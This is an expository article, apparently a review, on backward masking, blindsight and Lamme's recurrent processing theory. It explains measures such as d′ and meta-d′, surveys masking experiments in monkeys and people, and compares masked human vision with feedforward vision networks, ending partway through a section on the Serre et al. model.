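# Reproducing visual masking and blindsight in artificial vision networks

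## Masking, recurrence, blindsight and vision networks: the basic ideas

Visual masking and blindsight are two conditions in which people can respond correctly to things they say they did not see. In backward masking, a second stimulus, the mask, appears soon after a brief target and makes the target less visible. In blindsight, people with damage to the primary visual cortex (V1, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes) report seeing nothing in part of their visual field but perform better than chance on visual tasks there. A patient may point to a flash of light in that region, or guess which way it moved, and still insist that nothing was there. Researchers first noticed the ability in monkeys without V1 and coined the name only after finding something similar in human patients (Bensemann, Bao and colleagues, 2021, *Relating Blindsight and AI*).

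Both effects interest researchers who work on artificial vision networks, which are programs that learn to label photographs. If a mask or a brain injury can remove conscious sight but leave some visual processing intact, it should be possible to interrupt or damage a network in a comparable way and compare its errors with human ones. Much of this work draws on recurrent processing theory, the Amsterdam neuroscientist Victor Lamme's proposal that conscious vision depends on signals passing back and forth in the visual system, not just forward through it. A network that makes the same mistakes as people viewing masked images might give researchers a machine version of unconscious vision, or it might only be a good model of how often people answer correctly.

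### A masking trial

A participant looks at a small cross in the middle of a screen. A picture of a face or a house appears for 30 milliseconds. The screen goes blank for 10 milliseconds, and then a patch of scrambled picture fragments, the mask, fills the same spot for a few tenths of a second. The participant must then press one of two keys, "face" or "house". There is no "don't know" key, because people who can decline to answer often don't report weak hunches. Next, the participant rates how clearly they saw the picture, from nothing at all to a clear image. The experimenter repeats this several hundred times.

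The stimulus onset asynchrony, or SOA, is the time from the start of the target to the start of the mask. Here it is 40 milliseconds, 30 for the picture and 10 for the blank. Experimenters vary the SOA to control how long the visual system can process the picture before the mask appears. With a mask like this one and a long SOA, people usually name the picture and say they saw it. With a very short SOA, they do little better than guessing and report seeing nothing. At SOAs in between, participants can press the right key and still report having seen nothing. *Investigating the role of beta and gamma tACS in visual processing*, an experimental paper on conscious perception, uses the common label for this pattern, "blindsight-like" behaviour. The label describes participants' answers and does not establish that a healthy brain shown a masked picture is in the same state as a brain without V1.

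### The sweep forward and the traffic back

Signals from the retina pass through a relay in the thalamus to V1, and from there to areas that specialise in particular features such as colour or motion. *Behavior in Oblivion*, a review of subliminal priming, outlines this route. The feedforward sweep is the first pass of activity along it, before signals return from later areas. Lamme's *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness* (2006) puts the sweep at about 10 milliseconds per level and 100 to 150 milliseconds in total, up to the preparation of a possible movement. From their first impulses, some neurons respond selectively to motion, some to shape and some to faces, so a good part of what one would call recognition happens during this sweep.

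Recurrent processing uses connections within a stage or from later stages back to earlier ones. These connections give a neuron information from outside its own small patch of the image. For instance, a V1 neuron that responds to a short slanted line may fire differently depending on whether the line belongs to an object or to the background. Distinguishing the two requires information about the surrounding scene, which reaches the neuron from its neighbours or from later areas that cover more of the image.

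Lamme's theory is that a visual representation becomes conscious through recurrent processing, not through the feedforward sweep alone. He restated it in his contribution to *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* by Mudrik, Boly and colleagues (2025), which grew out of a public debate between proponents of rival theories. There he distinguishes four stages by how far signals get into the brain and whether they only go forward or also come back.

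| | Within visual areas | Reaching frontal areas |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward sweep | Stage 1: extraction of features such as colour, motion and orientation. Unconscious. | Stage 2: preparation of actions. Unconscious. |
| Recurrent processing | Stage 3: local exchange between higher and lower visual areas. Conscious. | Stage 4: widespread exchange, with working memory and report. Conscious and reportable. |

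The numbering does not strictly follow the order of events. Lamme has feature extraction running until about 100 milliseconds after the picture appears and the sweep reaching frontal areas at around 200 milliseconds, somewhat later than his 2006 estimate. He places the start of local recurrence at about the same time as the sweep's arrival in frontal areas. For Lamme, consciousness depends on the row (whether processing is recurrent), not the column (how far it spreads). He counts the sweep as unconscious even when it reaches frontal cortex, and he counts purely local recurrence at the back of the brain as conscious even if the person never reports it.

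The theory offers an explanation of how the mask works in the trial above. At 10 milliseconds a level, signals from the mask run about four levels behind signals from the picture. The picture's feedforward sweep stays ahead all the way up, but by the time feedback about the picture reaches the early areas, the neurons there are responding to the mask, and the recurrent exchange breaks off. In Lamme's reasoning, which *A Deeper Look at the “Neural Correlate of Consciousness”* summarises using the same 40-millisecond delay, the first stimulus still sets off a feedforward sweep, but the sweep from the second suppresses the recurrent processing that would have made the first visible. Other accounts of masking place the interference among the feedforward signals. If those are right, a mask does not isolate the feedforward sweep as neatly as this explanation requires.

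The theory makes two claims of quite different strength. The first is that recurrence is necessary for conscious vision, a view Lamme already described as gaining ground in 2006. The second is that local recurrence is sufficient, which he argues against most competing theories.

His main argument for it is about what seeing is like. A neuron that responds to faces signals a category, but someone who sees a face sees the category, shape, colour and position as one thing. An exchange between the areas that handle these features could plausibly join them. Lamme does not see what passing the result on to frontal areas would add to the explanation. In the 2006 paper he also argued from learning. Connections change strength when the neurons on both sides are active at the same time, and recurrence keeps both active, so recurrent activity leaves a lasting trace while the sweep leaves none. He even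 suggested defining consciousness as recurrent processing, though he said he was defending the approach more than the particular definition.

Stanislas Dehaene, who defends global neuronal workspace theory, places the start of consciousness at stage 4. He holds that information becomes conscious when a sudden, self-amplifying burst of activity broadcasts it across the brain, and that Lamme's third stage is only "preconscious". Higher-order theorists instead require a further representation that monitors the first one. Lamme himself concedes that the choice of criterion comes close to a matter of taste. *Is recurrent processing necessary and/or sufficient for consciousness?* (2010) disputes both claims, and *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* raises an objection that is hard to answer. If neither a denial nor a failure to discriminate can show that experience is absent,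 then only recurrence itself is left to show that it is present, and it is unclear what would count as a test.

The comparison that the proponents prepared for the paper by Mudrik and colleagues classes recurrent processing theory as functionalist. On this reading, certain functions, such as grouping features into objects, explain consciousness, and recurrent connections happen to carry them out in most brains. A loop in a computer program would therefore matter little unless it carried out the same functions.

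### Two kinds of network

A feedforward network is an artificial network in which signals pass once from input to output. The most familiar kind for images is the convolutional network. Bensemann and colleagues note that its design drew on the human visual system.

A convolutional network receives an image as a grid of numbers, with three for each pixel if the image is in colour. Its first layer slides a set of filters across the grid. Each filter is a small grid of weights, often three by three. At every position, the network multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. For example, in a black-and-white image where 0 is dark and 1 is bright, a filter might have −1s in its left column, 0s in its middle column and 1s in its right column. Over a patch that is dark on the left and bright on the right, the sum is 3. Over an evenly bright patch, it is 0. The filter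 therefore detects vertical edges that go from dark on the left to bright on the right, and its output is a map of where they are.

The network then applies a nonlinear step, most often by setting negative sums to zero. Without a nonlinear step, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer. Many networks also shrink the maps between layers by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so that the exact position of a feature matters less. Filters in the second layer work on the maps from the first and can respond to combinations of edges, while filters in later layers can respond to textures and parts of objects. A final layer converts the last set of maps into one score for each category, and the category with the highest score is the network's answer. Training sets the weights by starting from random values, running labelled pictures through the network, and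 adjusting every weight in the direction that reduces the error.

Like the feedforward sweep in the brain, a feedforward vision network processes its input in one pass through a fixed series of stages, with no feedback from later stages to earlier ones. This makes it a candidate model of what the sweep could achieve on its own.

A recurrent network is one whose state at one time step feeds into its state at the next. In its simplest form:

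h(t) = f(W·x(t) + U·h(t−1))

The time step is t, and the input at that step is x(t), a list of numbers. The state h(t) lists the activities of all the units at step t, and h(t−1) lists them one step earlier. W holds the weights from the input to the units, and U holds the weights from the units to one another. f is the nonlinear step again, applied to each unit separately. Most working versions also add a constant for each unit.

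A single unit can show what U does. In this example, W is 1, U is 0.5, the state starts at 0, and f sets negative values to zero. If an input of 1 stays on, the state goes 1, 1.5, 1.75 and approaches 2, so the response keeps changing although the input does not. If the input lasts only one step and a blank follows, the state goes 1, 0.5, 0.25, a fading trace of the input. With U at 0, which is the feedforward case, the unit gives 1 while the input is on and 0 as soon as it has gone. A mask can therefore arrive while a recurrent network still holds a trace of the target, which cannot happen in a feedforward network that takes one image at a time.

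If h lists the units of one layer, U contains only sideways connections. If it lists the units of several layers, U can also contain connections from later layers to earlier ones, which correspond to feedback in the brain. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020) point out that recurrent and feedforward networks are not sharply distinct, since one can unroll a recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps, that is, rewrite it as a deeper feedforward network with the same outputs.

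### Measuring what an observer can tell, and what it can tell about itself

The percentage of correct answers is a poor measure of masked vision, because it mixes how well people tell the pictures apart with how willing they are to give one answer over the other. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", separates the two. In the face-or-house trial, count the answer "face" to a face as a hit and the answer "face" to a house as a false alarm. Then

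d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in units of its standard deviation. A proportion of 50% sits at 0, 80% at about 0.84 and 20% at about −0.84. An observer with 80% hits and 20% false alarms therefore has a d′ of about 1.68. Suppose a more cautious observer answers "face" only when fairly sure, and has 50% hits and just under 5% false alarms. This observer gets about 73% of the trials right where the other got 80%, if faces and houses come up equally often, and yet d′ is again about 1.68. Someone who answers "face" on every trial has as many false alarms as hits, proportionally, and scores 0.

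A d′ of 0 is the strictest standard for invisibility. Lamme's *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing* (2020) calls this objective invisibility and treats it as a safe basis for assuming that the person had no conscious sensation, provided there were enough trials to estimate d′ properly. With too few trials, a d′ above 0 can go undetected. For example, an unbiased observer who is right 55% of the time has a true d′ of about 0.25. Over 100 trials, chance typically moves a score by five percentage points in either direction, so that observer will often be indistinguishable from someone who is guessing.

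A less strict standard is to ask participants what they saw. On the perceptual awareness scale, they rate this from 1 (nothing) to 4 (a clear image). Participants often give a 1 to stimuli with a d′ above 0, and Lamme calls these stimuli subjectively invisible. The scale also has a weakness, because the threshold depends on how the labels are worded and how participants interpret them.

A third approach uses confidence. Experimenters ask participants after each answer how sure they are, then check whether they are surer when they are right. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well an observer's confidence separates correct from incorrect answers. One measure of it is the type-2 AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A type-2 judgement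 is about one's own answer, while a type-1 judgement is about the stimulus. For example, if an observer gives three correct answers with confidence 4, 3 and 2, and two wrong ones with confidence 3 and 1, there are six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The correct answer has higher confidence in four pairs, the wrong answer has higher confidence in one, and one is a tie, so the type-2 AUROC is 4.5 out of 6, or 0.75. A value of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about accuracy.

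This number rises as the task gets easier, even if the observer has become no better at self-assessment, because correct answers then rest on stronger evidence and confidence tracks accuracy better. Meta-d′ corrects for this by putting confidence on the same scale as d′. It is the d′ that would produce the recorded confidence ratings if the observer's confidence made full use of the evidence behind its answers. If an observer has a d′ of 1.68 and a meta-d′ of 1.68, its confidence uses all of that evidence. If its meta-d′ were near 0 instead, it would still answer well but could hardly tell which answers were right, which is roughly what one would expect of blindsight.

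All of these measures except the awareness scale need only a record of answers and confidence. A network that assigns a probability to each category provides both, so researchers can calculate d′, type-2 AUROC and meta-d′ for it with the same formulas they use for people.

### Why researchers want an unconscious condition

When someone recognises a face, nearly everything in the visual system is active, from the retina to the areas that prepare a response, so a recording cannot show which activity goes with conscious perception. Researchers therefore compare a conscious condition, in which the observer perceives a stimulus, with an unconscious one, in which the observer processes it without consciously perceiving it. Masking is popular for this because it can change visibility while the picture, its duration and the task stay the same. Activity that occurs in both conditions cannot be sufficient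 for conscious vision, but activity found only in the conscious condition is a candidate for what consciousness depends on or makes possible.

The comparison depends on sorting trials into conscious and unconscious, and researchers do not sort them consistently. Lamme gives the example of blindsight patients, who can point correctly at an object they cannot detect. Researchers count this pointing as unconscious. But when patients with neglect, who ignore one side of space, usually after damage to the parietal lobe, fail to look at or handle an object there, researchers have taken the failure as a sign that the object did not reach consciousness. Because blindsight researchers treat reaching for an object as unconscious processing while neglect researchers treat it as evidence of consciousness, they have located conscious vision in different parts of the brain.

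Stephen Fleming, who presents higher-order theories in the paper by Mudrik and colleagues, worries that most experiments don't separate sensitivity to a stimulus from conscious experience of it. Plants, cameras and thermometers all have some sensitivity to their surroundings, but few people think they are conscious of what they register. In most experiments, however, sensitivity and experience change together. A shorter SOA usually lowers both accuracy and visibility, so a difference in brain activity between the two conditions may only reflect better performance in one of them. Fleming proposes matching d′ across the conditions and looking for cases where only confidence or reported experience differs.

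## What masking experiments in people and monkeys show

A mask usually lowers accuracy and visibility together, so behaviour alone rarely shows which part of visual processing the mask has disturbed. Brain recordings can narrow this down. The first recordings used to support the claim that masks interrupt recurrent processing came from monkeys looking at fields of short lines.

### Figure and background in V1

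Lamme (1995), in *The neurophysiology of figure-ground segregation in primary visual cortex*, filled a screen with line segments of one orientation, except for a square patch where the segments had another. In other displays, dots in the patch moved in a different direction from those around it. In both cases, the patch stands out as a figure. Lamme trained macaques to move their eyes to the patch while he recorded from neurons in V1.

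A V1 neuron responds only to a small part of the screen, its receptive field, which can lie inside or outside the patch. Experimenters can choose the line orientations so that the receptive field contains exactly the same lines in both cases. The neuron's first burst of firing is then the same, but the neuron soon fires more if the lines belong to the figure than if they belong to the background. Researchers call this extra firing figure-ground modulation.

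Lamme, Zipser and Spekreijse (2002), in *Masking interrupts figure-ground signals in V1*, then added a patterned mask less than 100 milliseconds after the figure. At the intervals that made the figure undetectable, the figure-ground modulation disappeared, while the initial responses to the lines were unchanged. *Common-onset masking terminates the temporal evolution of orientation repulsion* reports that at intermediate intervals between figure and mask, the mask weakened the modulation but left the neurons' preference for particular orientations intact. The monkeys' success in finding the figure also followed the strength of the modulation more closely than it followed orientation selectivity.

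Concluding from this that the mask interrupts feedback requires assuming that figure-ground modulation comes from higher visual areas. The modulation shrinks when experimenters remove cortical feedback to V1, which supports this assumption. However, *Masking of Figure-Ground Texture and Single Targets by Surround Inhibition* builds on a model of spiking neurons that separates figure from ground using only feedforward connections, and attributes the mask's effect to inhibition from the surrounding region. Interrupted feedback would explain the loss of the figure signal, but a model without feedback can lose it too.

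In 2007 Fahrenfort, Scholte and Lamme looked for the same pattern in people using electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp. Participants had to detect a square that differed from its background only in texture and was followed by a partly overlapping mask. Even when they detected the square no better than chance, the initial activity in higher visual areas was intact, but later activity in early visual areas was missing. *Probing feedforward and feedback contributions to awareness with visual masking*, a review of this physiology, likens the human findings to those from single neurons. The order of events supports Lamme's account, because if the signal had failed before reaching the higher areas, they should have shown little activity.

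According to that review, masks generally spare V1 activity for about the first 100 milliseconds after the target appears and suppress it afterwards. Only the later activity correlates with reports of seeing the target. Boehler and colleagues timed the return signal more finely with magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. According to *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions*, they found a change in V1 activity between 100 and 120 milliseconds on trials where participants recognised the target despite the mask. This was about 27 milliseconds after the first V1 signals and 11 milliseconds after signals from the areas beyond V1. The change occurred regardless of where participants directed their attention, whereas the effects of attention appeared only at 250 to 300 milliseconds. The timing is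 consistent with fast feedback, but a short delay between two areas does not prove that one drove the other.

*Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* (2025) compared early with late masks to test whether a mask simply makes the brain's response noisier. Classifiers, programs trained to identify the stimulus from brain activity, still worked well within the early-mask condition, but they did worse when trained on one condition and tested on the other. An early mask therefore seems to change the pattern of activity and not just its clarity. The researchers attribute the change to disrupted recurrence, but acknowledge that others have criticized this use of masks.

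### The forward signal suffers too

A neuron in a later area receives feedforward input for as long as V1 keeps responding to the picture. A mask that replaces the picture can therefore end this input as well as any feedback.

In *Processing speed in the cerebral cortex and the neurophysiology of visual masking*, Rolls and Tovee (1994) recorded from the temporal cortex of macaques, where some neurons respond selectively to faces. They showed a face for 16 milliseconds and followed it at different intervals with a mask, either a pattern or another face. At an SOA of 20 milliseconds, the face-selective neurons fired for only 20 to 30 milliseconds. Information about the face had evidently reached the temporal cortex, as recurrent processing theory requires. But an observer whose neurons respond this briefly lacks feedback and also has less feedforward evidence.

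Macknik and Livingstone offered a different explanation in 1998, after finding in recordings from monkey V1 that a backward mask suppressed the burst of firing that follows the target's disappearance. For a brief target, this burst comes late in the response, so a researcher could mistake its loss for a loss of feedback. Macknik and Martinez-Conde later attributed masking to lateral inhibition, in which active neurons suppress their neighbours, at several levels of the visual system. *Beyond core object recognition*, which tested masking on partly hidden objects, points out that lateral inhibition is still a kind of recurrence, since it uses connections within a stage. It differs from the exchange between higher and lower areas that Lamme describes, and a network could include one without the other.

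Experimenters also have trouble separating responses to the target from responses to the mask in their recordings. *Single-neuron correlates of visual consciousness in human lateral occipital complex* (2025) used electrode arrays implanted in a human brain region that responds to objects. The researchers tested four arrays with unmasked 16-millisecond images, and a classifier could identify the image's category above chance from only two of them. At one of these two arrays, 99% of the recorded signals also responded to the mask alone. If a classifier fails on masked trials at that array, the target signal may have disappeared, or the response to the mask may have obscured it.

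### Masking curves

Plotting visibility against SOA gives one of two shapes, and a model of masking has to produce both. When the mask is stronger than the target, for example because it has higher contrast or lasts longer, masking is monotonic, or type A: visibility is lowest at the shortest SOAs and rises steadily as the SOA increases. With a weaker mask, the curve can be U-shaped, or type B. The target is easy to see when the mask starts at the same time, hard to see when the mask starts some tens of milliseconds later, and easy to see again at longer delays. Type B curves are typical of metacontrast, in which the mask fits around the edge of the target without covering it.

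If a mask only stopped the processing of the target, an earlier mask would always do more damage. This fits the monotonic curve but not the U-shaped one. *The role of feedback in visual masking and visual processing* describes the best-known explanation for the U-shaped curve, Breitmeyer and Ganz's two-channel model. The model assumes that every stimulus sends signals through a fast, short-lived channel and a slow, sustained one, and that the mask's fast signals suppress the target's slow signals where the channels meet in the cortex. Suppose the slow signals take 50 milliseconds longer to get there. If the target and mask start together, the mask's fast signals arrive 50 milliseconds too early to suppress the target's slow ones much. If the mask starts 50 milliseconds after the target, these signals arrive together and the target is hardest to see. The original model explains the curve without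 feedback, although Breitmeyer and Öğmen's later version includes it.

If the difference between the channels is fixed, masking should peak at a fixed SOA. Macknik and Livingstone tested this by varying how long the stimuli lasted, and found that the peak depended more on when the target and mask ended than on when they began. This fits their finding about the burst after the target disappears. An experiment that varies only the SOA may therefore miss the effect of stimulus duration.

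Other models produce masking from interactions between neighbouring neurons. Hermens and Ernst (2008), in *Visual backward masking*, combined lateral excitation and inhibition that operate on different time scales. Their simple model reproduced many effects of timing and also of the mask's spatial layout, which most earlier models had neglected. *A dynamic spatiotemporal normalization model captures perceptual and neural effects* (2025) instead divides each simulated neuron's response by the pooled activity around it in space and time. This model produces masking only if the response to the first stimulus outlasts the stimulus, so that it overlaps with the response to the second. Masking is stronger at an SOA of 250 milliseconds than at 500, though both intervals are much longer than those in the experiments above.

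In object substitution masking, the mask appears with the target rather than after it, so the SOA is zero. The mask can be just four dots around the target, and it stays on after the target disappears. Participants usually identify the target if they know where to look, but they often fail if they have to spread their attention over many items.

Di Lollo, Enns and Rensink (2000) found two separate processes in experiments of this kind. The early process depended on physical factors such as the brightness to which the eyes had adapted, while the later one depended on attention and grew with the number of items on display. They argued that feedforward theories could not explain the later process, and they fitted the data closely with a computer model that repeatedly compares a high-level hypothesis with current activity at a lower level. *Delayed Reentrant Processing Impairs Visual Awareness*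 argues that a coarse representation of target and mask travels forward and triggers feedback to confirm what was there. This takes more rounds when attention is spread out. By the time the feedback arrives, only the dots remain on the screen, and they replace the target in the person's perception.

To reproduce this effect, a model needs an input that changes over time and a mechanism by which attention changes how long processing takes. A model without either could still fit a monotonic curve perfectly if it received less of the target as the SOA shrank.

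### An illusion that returns under a mask

Most masking experiments measure how much worse people perform with a mask. Experiments that lead people to a particular wrong answer are more informative, because the error indicates what the brain had worked out before the mask took effect. *Common-onset masking terminates the temporal evolution of orientation repulsion* is closer to this kind of experiment because it studied how a mask changes the appearance of a line. A line looks tilted away from the lines around it, and this effect takes time to build up. The mask stopped the buildup, so participants saw a different tilt than they would have without the mask.

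Zhaoping (2026), in *The dominance of feedback mechanisms for perception in the central visual field*, used the flip tilt illusion. The orientation of two neighbouring dots is that of the line joining them. If one dot is black and the other white, on a grey background, the pair looks rotated by 90 degrees, but normally only when seen out of the corner of the eye.

V1 is the likely source of the error. Many V1 neurons have a strip that responds to light beside a parallel strip that responds to dark, and signal an edge running along the strips. A white dot on one strip and a black dot on the other will excite such a neuron, but the line joining the dots is at right angles to the edge that the neuron signals. Two dots of the same colour don't cause this conflict. Other V1 neurons respond to same-colour pairs but not to mixed ones, so V1 as a whole contains enough information to correct the error.

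Zhaoping's broader theory addresses why people make the mistake only in peripheral vision. Zhaoping (2025), in *Vision*, starts from an old estimate that people recognise about 40 bits of visual information per second, out of roughly a megabyte per second that leaves the eye. The theory holds that most of the loss begins at the output of V1. Later areas form a provisional interpretation from the little they receive, then use feedback to retrieve relevant detail from V1, mainly for the centre of gaze. Tracer injections in marmosets support the anatomical part of the theory, showing that feedback connections from object-recognition areas are about ten times denser in the part of V1 that represents central vision than in the part that represents the periphery. If a mask replaces the dots before the feedback arrives, there should be nothing useful left to retrieve, and people should see the illusion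 even when looking straight at the dots.

In the experiment, a circular field of dot pairs appeared in the centre of the screen for 10, 20, 30, 40, 60 or 100 milliseconds. A dense pattern of small black and white squares immediately replaced it, so the duration of the dots was also the stimulus onset asynchrony (SOA). The pattern stayed until the observer answered whether most pairs tilted clockwise or anticlockwise. Twenty-one people practised on same-colour pairs, and the fifteen who became good enough took the test, each contributing 2,128 trials to the analysis.

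At 10 milliseconds, observers were right about 60% of the time with same-colour pairs but significantly less than half the time with black-and-white pairs. A mask that only removed information could lower accuracy to 50% but no further, so the observers must have been using misleading information. At 20 milliseconds, accuracy was still slightly below chance, though no longer significantly, and at 100 milliseconds it was nearly perfect.

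Zhaoping also mixed the two kinds of pair in equal numbers. In the uniform display, all the pairs tilted the same way. In the conflicting display, the black-and-white pairs were at right angles to the same-colour pairs, and observers normally judged the tilt by the same-colour pairs. V1 signals a tilt at right angles to the real one for black-and-white pairs, so its signals for the two kinds of pair agree in the conflicting display but not in the uniform one. Observers did better on the conflicting display at durations below 30 milliseconds and better on the uniform display at durations above 30.

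The study's model treats the probability of a correct answer, A, as a function of a decision signal S with a feedforward part and a feedback part:

A(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−S(t))), where S(t) = S_ff(t) + S_fb(t)

S_ff(t) = F·[1 − exp(−t/T_ff)]

S_fb(t) = B·[1 − exp(−(t/T_fb)²)] once t is longer than T_ff, and close to 0 before that

Here t is the time before the mask, F and B are the strengths that the feedforward and feedback parts approach as t increases, and T_ff and T_fb set how quickly they approach them. The best fit gave F = 0.80 for same-colour pairs and −0.48 for black-and-white pairs, with B = 5.97 for both. T_ff was 16.6 milliseconds. T_fb was 35.4 milliseconds for same-colour pairs, where feedback reinforces the initial response, and 90.2 milliseconds for black-and-white pairs, where feedback must reverse it. These times describe how quickly each part builds up rather than when it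 arrives. For example, feedback reaches 63% of its full strength when t equals T_fb.

With these values, the feedforward part alone could never take accuracy above 69% for same-colour pairs, and it would hold accuracy for black-and-white pairs at 38% however long the dots stayed on. Adding feedback raises accuracy for black-and-white pairs to about 98% at 100 milliseconds. With six fitted parameters, the model matches all 24 average scores to within about their measurement error, although at 20 and 30 milliseconds the false V1 signals affect the mixed displays more than the model predicts. Zhaoping also fitted a feedforward model with six parameters, and its misfit, adjusted for the number of parameters, was about four times as large.

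That comparison is less decisive than it looks, because the feedforward model has a single stage whose signal cannot change sign, so it could never produce scores that start below chance and end above it. A feedforward system with a quick, crude pathway and a slower, more detailed one might produce such scores. The data strongly support two stages, but the reasons for calling the second one feedback come from the theory and from physiology. The estimated lag of about 20 milliseconds between feedforward processing and confirming feedback fits the physiology well, since other researchers have found lags of 10 to 40 milliseconds with brain stimulation and recordings.

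The two feedback times also make it harder to say that a mask cuts off recurrence at a particular SOA. A mask at 50 milliseconds would come too late to do much harm when the first guess is right, but early enough to prevent the correction of a wrong one. Zhaoping suggests that correcting a wrong guess takes several rounds of feedback. Zhaoping also questions the common view that vision is mostly feedforward in the first 150 milliseconds, a view that helped inspire feedforward networks as models of the visual system. The observers only had to choose a direction of tilt, so the experiment concerns what determines their answers and does not show what they consciously saw.

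### Features that stay together under a mask

If Lamme is right that recurrent exchange joins an object's features, a mask that prevents the exchange should leave them separate. *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (Thorat and Chopra, 2026) reviews a 2015 experiment in which Keizer and colleagues tested a simple form of this prediction. Participants saw two small striped patches in succession and responded to the orientation of the second. If the brain has stored the first patch's orientation and location together, repeating only one of them should bring back the other, which then conflicts with the second patch. For example, participants should respond more slowly to a patch in the same place with a different orientation than to one that repeats both features or neither. The size of this delay is the measure of binding.

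A mask followed the first patch. The researchers adjusted the effective masks for each participant until detection fell to chance, checked detection again after the task, and excluded anyone who could still detect the patch reliably. The binding effect was 8.6 milliseconds with ineffective masks and 5.8 with effective ones. Both effects were significant in one-sided tests, but the difference between them was not. When the analysis included participants who had done poorly on the main task, there was still a binding effect overall, but it was no longer significant in either masking condition separately. The result is therefore fragile, and the lack of a significant difference between the conditions does not show that the mask had no effect on binding.

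If the finding holds, Lamme can reasonably reply that joining orientation and location may require no exchange between areas, since individual V1 neurons already respond to a particular orientation at a particular place. Persistence is harder for him to explain. He argues from learning that the sweep leaves no lasting trace, yet here a patch that participants could not detect affected their response to a later one. Either the sweep can leave a short-lived trace, or some recurrent processing survived the mask without making the patch visible. The second possibility is worse for his theory, since he holds that recurrence is sufficient for conscious vision.

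More demanding kinds of integration seem more vulnerable to masking. An EEG experiment combined masking with the attentional blink, a brief failure to notice a second target shown soon after a first. Participants judged whether fragments formed a complete surface, and both manipulations impaired their judgements. A classifier could still detect the integrated surface in brain activity when participants were inattentive, but masking removed all sign of it while leaving feedforward processing intact. A theory that ties integration to recurrence can fit both experiments if it exempts features that single neurons already combine.

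### Other theories, same data

The surface experiment seems to directly support Lamme, who would say that inattentive participants saw the surface but could not report it. Dehaene can accept the same recordings, because in global workspace theory the unattended surface is preconscious, meaning it is processed well enough to become conscious but is not broadcast. A masked surface fails earlier, because its signal is too weak or too brief to start the self-amplifying burst. The loss of figure-ground signals in V1 would then be one reason the burst fails, rather than the loss of consciousness itself.

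In Boehler's timings, the V1 change that accompanies recognition comes well before any effect of attention, which seems to support Lamme. But a mask that blocks an early step also blocks every later step that relies on it. If local recurrence normally feeds the burst, a masking experiment will remove both, and the loss of local recurrence will always seem to be the cause of the lost visibility.

Ben-Haim and colleagues (2021) showed participants a cue for 17 milliseconds and told them to respond to the opposite location. Participants scored below chance when they reported no awareness of the cue, as though it had drawn the response to its own location, and above chance when they were more aware of it. Workspace theorists can also cite this result, because a signal that reaches many systems at once should make this kind of rule-following possible. Thorat and Chopra treat it only as supporting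 evidence, because the signal may simply have been stronger in the trials with awareness.

On a higher-order account, a mask may leave the sensory signal good enough for a correct guess but stop the brain from registering it as seen. Neither an intact sweep nor a missing V1 modulation counts against this account, because both concern the sensory signal rather than how the brain monitors it. Testing the account requires comparing visibility at matched performance, as Fleming asks. The U-shaped curve makes this possible because two SOAs, one on each side of the dip, can give the same accuracy. Any difference in visibility between them then can't be due to a difference in accuracy.

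### What a mask removes

A backward mask removes the later part of the brain's response to a target. In V1, this is roughly everything after the first 100 milliseconds, including feedback from higher areas, exchanges between neighbouring neurons, continued feedforward input and the response to the target's disappearance. There is good evidence that the mask removes feedback, especially for figures that depend on texture, but evidence is lacking that feedback is the only loss or always the main one. The face-selective neurons that stopped firing after 20 to 30 milliseconds are evidence against that idea.

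The initial response to simple features usually survives masking, as does enough feedforward activity to produce a guess, a systematic error or a few milliseconds of interference. What else survives depends on both the task and the delay between target and mask onset (SOA). By Zhaoping's estimates, someone who sees a target for 50 milliseconds before the mask probably has time for one round of feedback, which is enough if the first guess was right.

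## Comparing masked people with feedforward and recurrent networks

The simplest way to compare people under masking with artificial networks is to show the mask only to the people. Researchers run an ordinary masking experiment, then give a network the same kind of pictures without a mask and compare its answers with the people's.

The comparison assumes that a mask stops recurrent processing, leaving the viewer with only the feedforward sweep, and that a feedforward network does roughly what the sweep does. If so, the network's answers should resemble those of people who see masked pictures. People who see no mask should do better than both, particularly on pictures that are hard to make out. Later experiments added recurrent networks, which by the same reasoning should resemble people who see no mask. The feedforward network needs no mask because it already lacks the recurrent connections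 that a mask supposedly disables in the brain.

*Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition* (2016) openly states the main assumption, that showing noise after an image will "minimize the effects of back projections from higher visual areas", or feedback. In that experiment, 26 people saw each image for 25 milliseconds, a blank screen for another 25 and a noise pattern for 100, and then chose among five categories.

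VanRullen (2008) notes in *The power of the feed-forward sweep* that people can categorise a new scene in less than 150 milliseconds. A mask shown about 30 milliseconds after the scene has almost no effect on accurate responses made within 30 milliseconds of the earliest ones. These responses apparently rely on a feedforward sweep that stays ahead of the mask, as in Lamme's account. VanRullen adds that simulations of the first wave of impulses can categorise crudely, though awareness of the scene probably requires feedback. The timing argument covers only people's fastest responses, whereas comparisons with networks usually count all responses, including slower ones that the mask had time to affect.

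### A feedforward model that matches masked people

Serre, Oliva and Poggio (2007), in *A feedforward architecture accounts for rapid categorization*, built the best-known case for the comparison. Their model predates today's deep networks. It alternates two kinds of layer, named after the simple and complex cells that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described in the visual cortex. A simple unit compares its inputs x with a stored pattern w:

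y = exp(−Σ(w_j − x_j)² / 2σ²)

The response y is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the input differs more from the pattern, at a rate set by σ. A complex unit takes the largest response among simple units that detect the same pattern at slightly different positions and sizes. As in a convolutional network, this makes exact position matter less, and later layers respond to more complicated shapes.

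The model had about 10 million units. Its middle layers learned their patterns from unlabeled natural images, and only the top stages were trained on the task of detecting whether a photograph contained an animal. Serre and colleagues set the properties of the early layers from recordings of real neurons and did not adjust any part of the model to fit the human answers.

The experiment used 600 photographs with animals and 600 without, in four groups that ranged from close-ups of heads to small, distant animals. Twenty-four people saw each photograph for 20 milliseconds, then a blank for 30 and a mask for 80, so the SOA was 50 milliseconds. People classified 80% of the photographs correctly and the model 82%. The d′ of the people and the model did not differ significantly in any of the four groups. When photographs were turned sideways or upside down, the model also did about as well as people,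 although it was trained only on upright ones.

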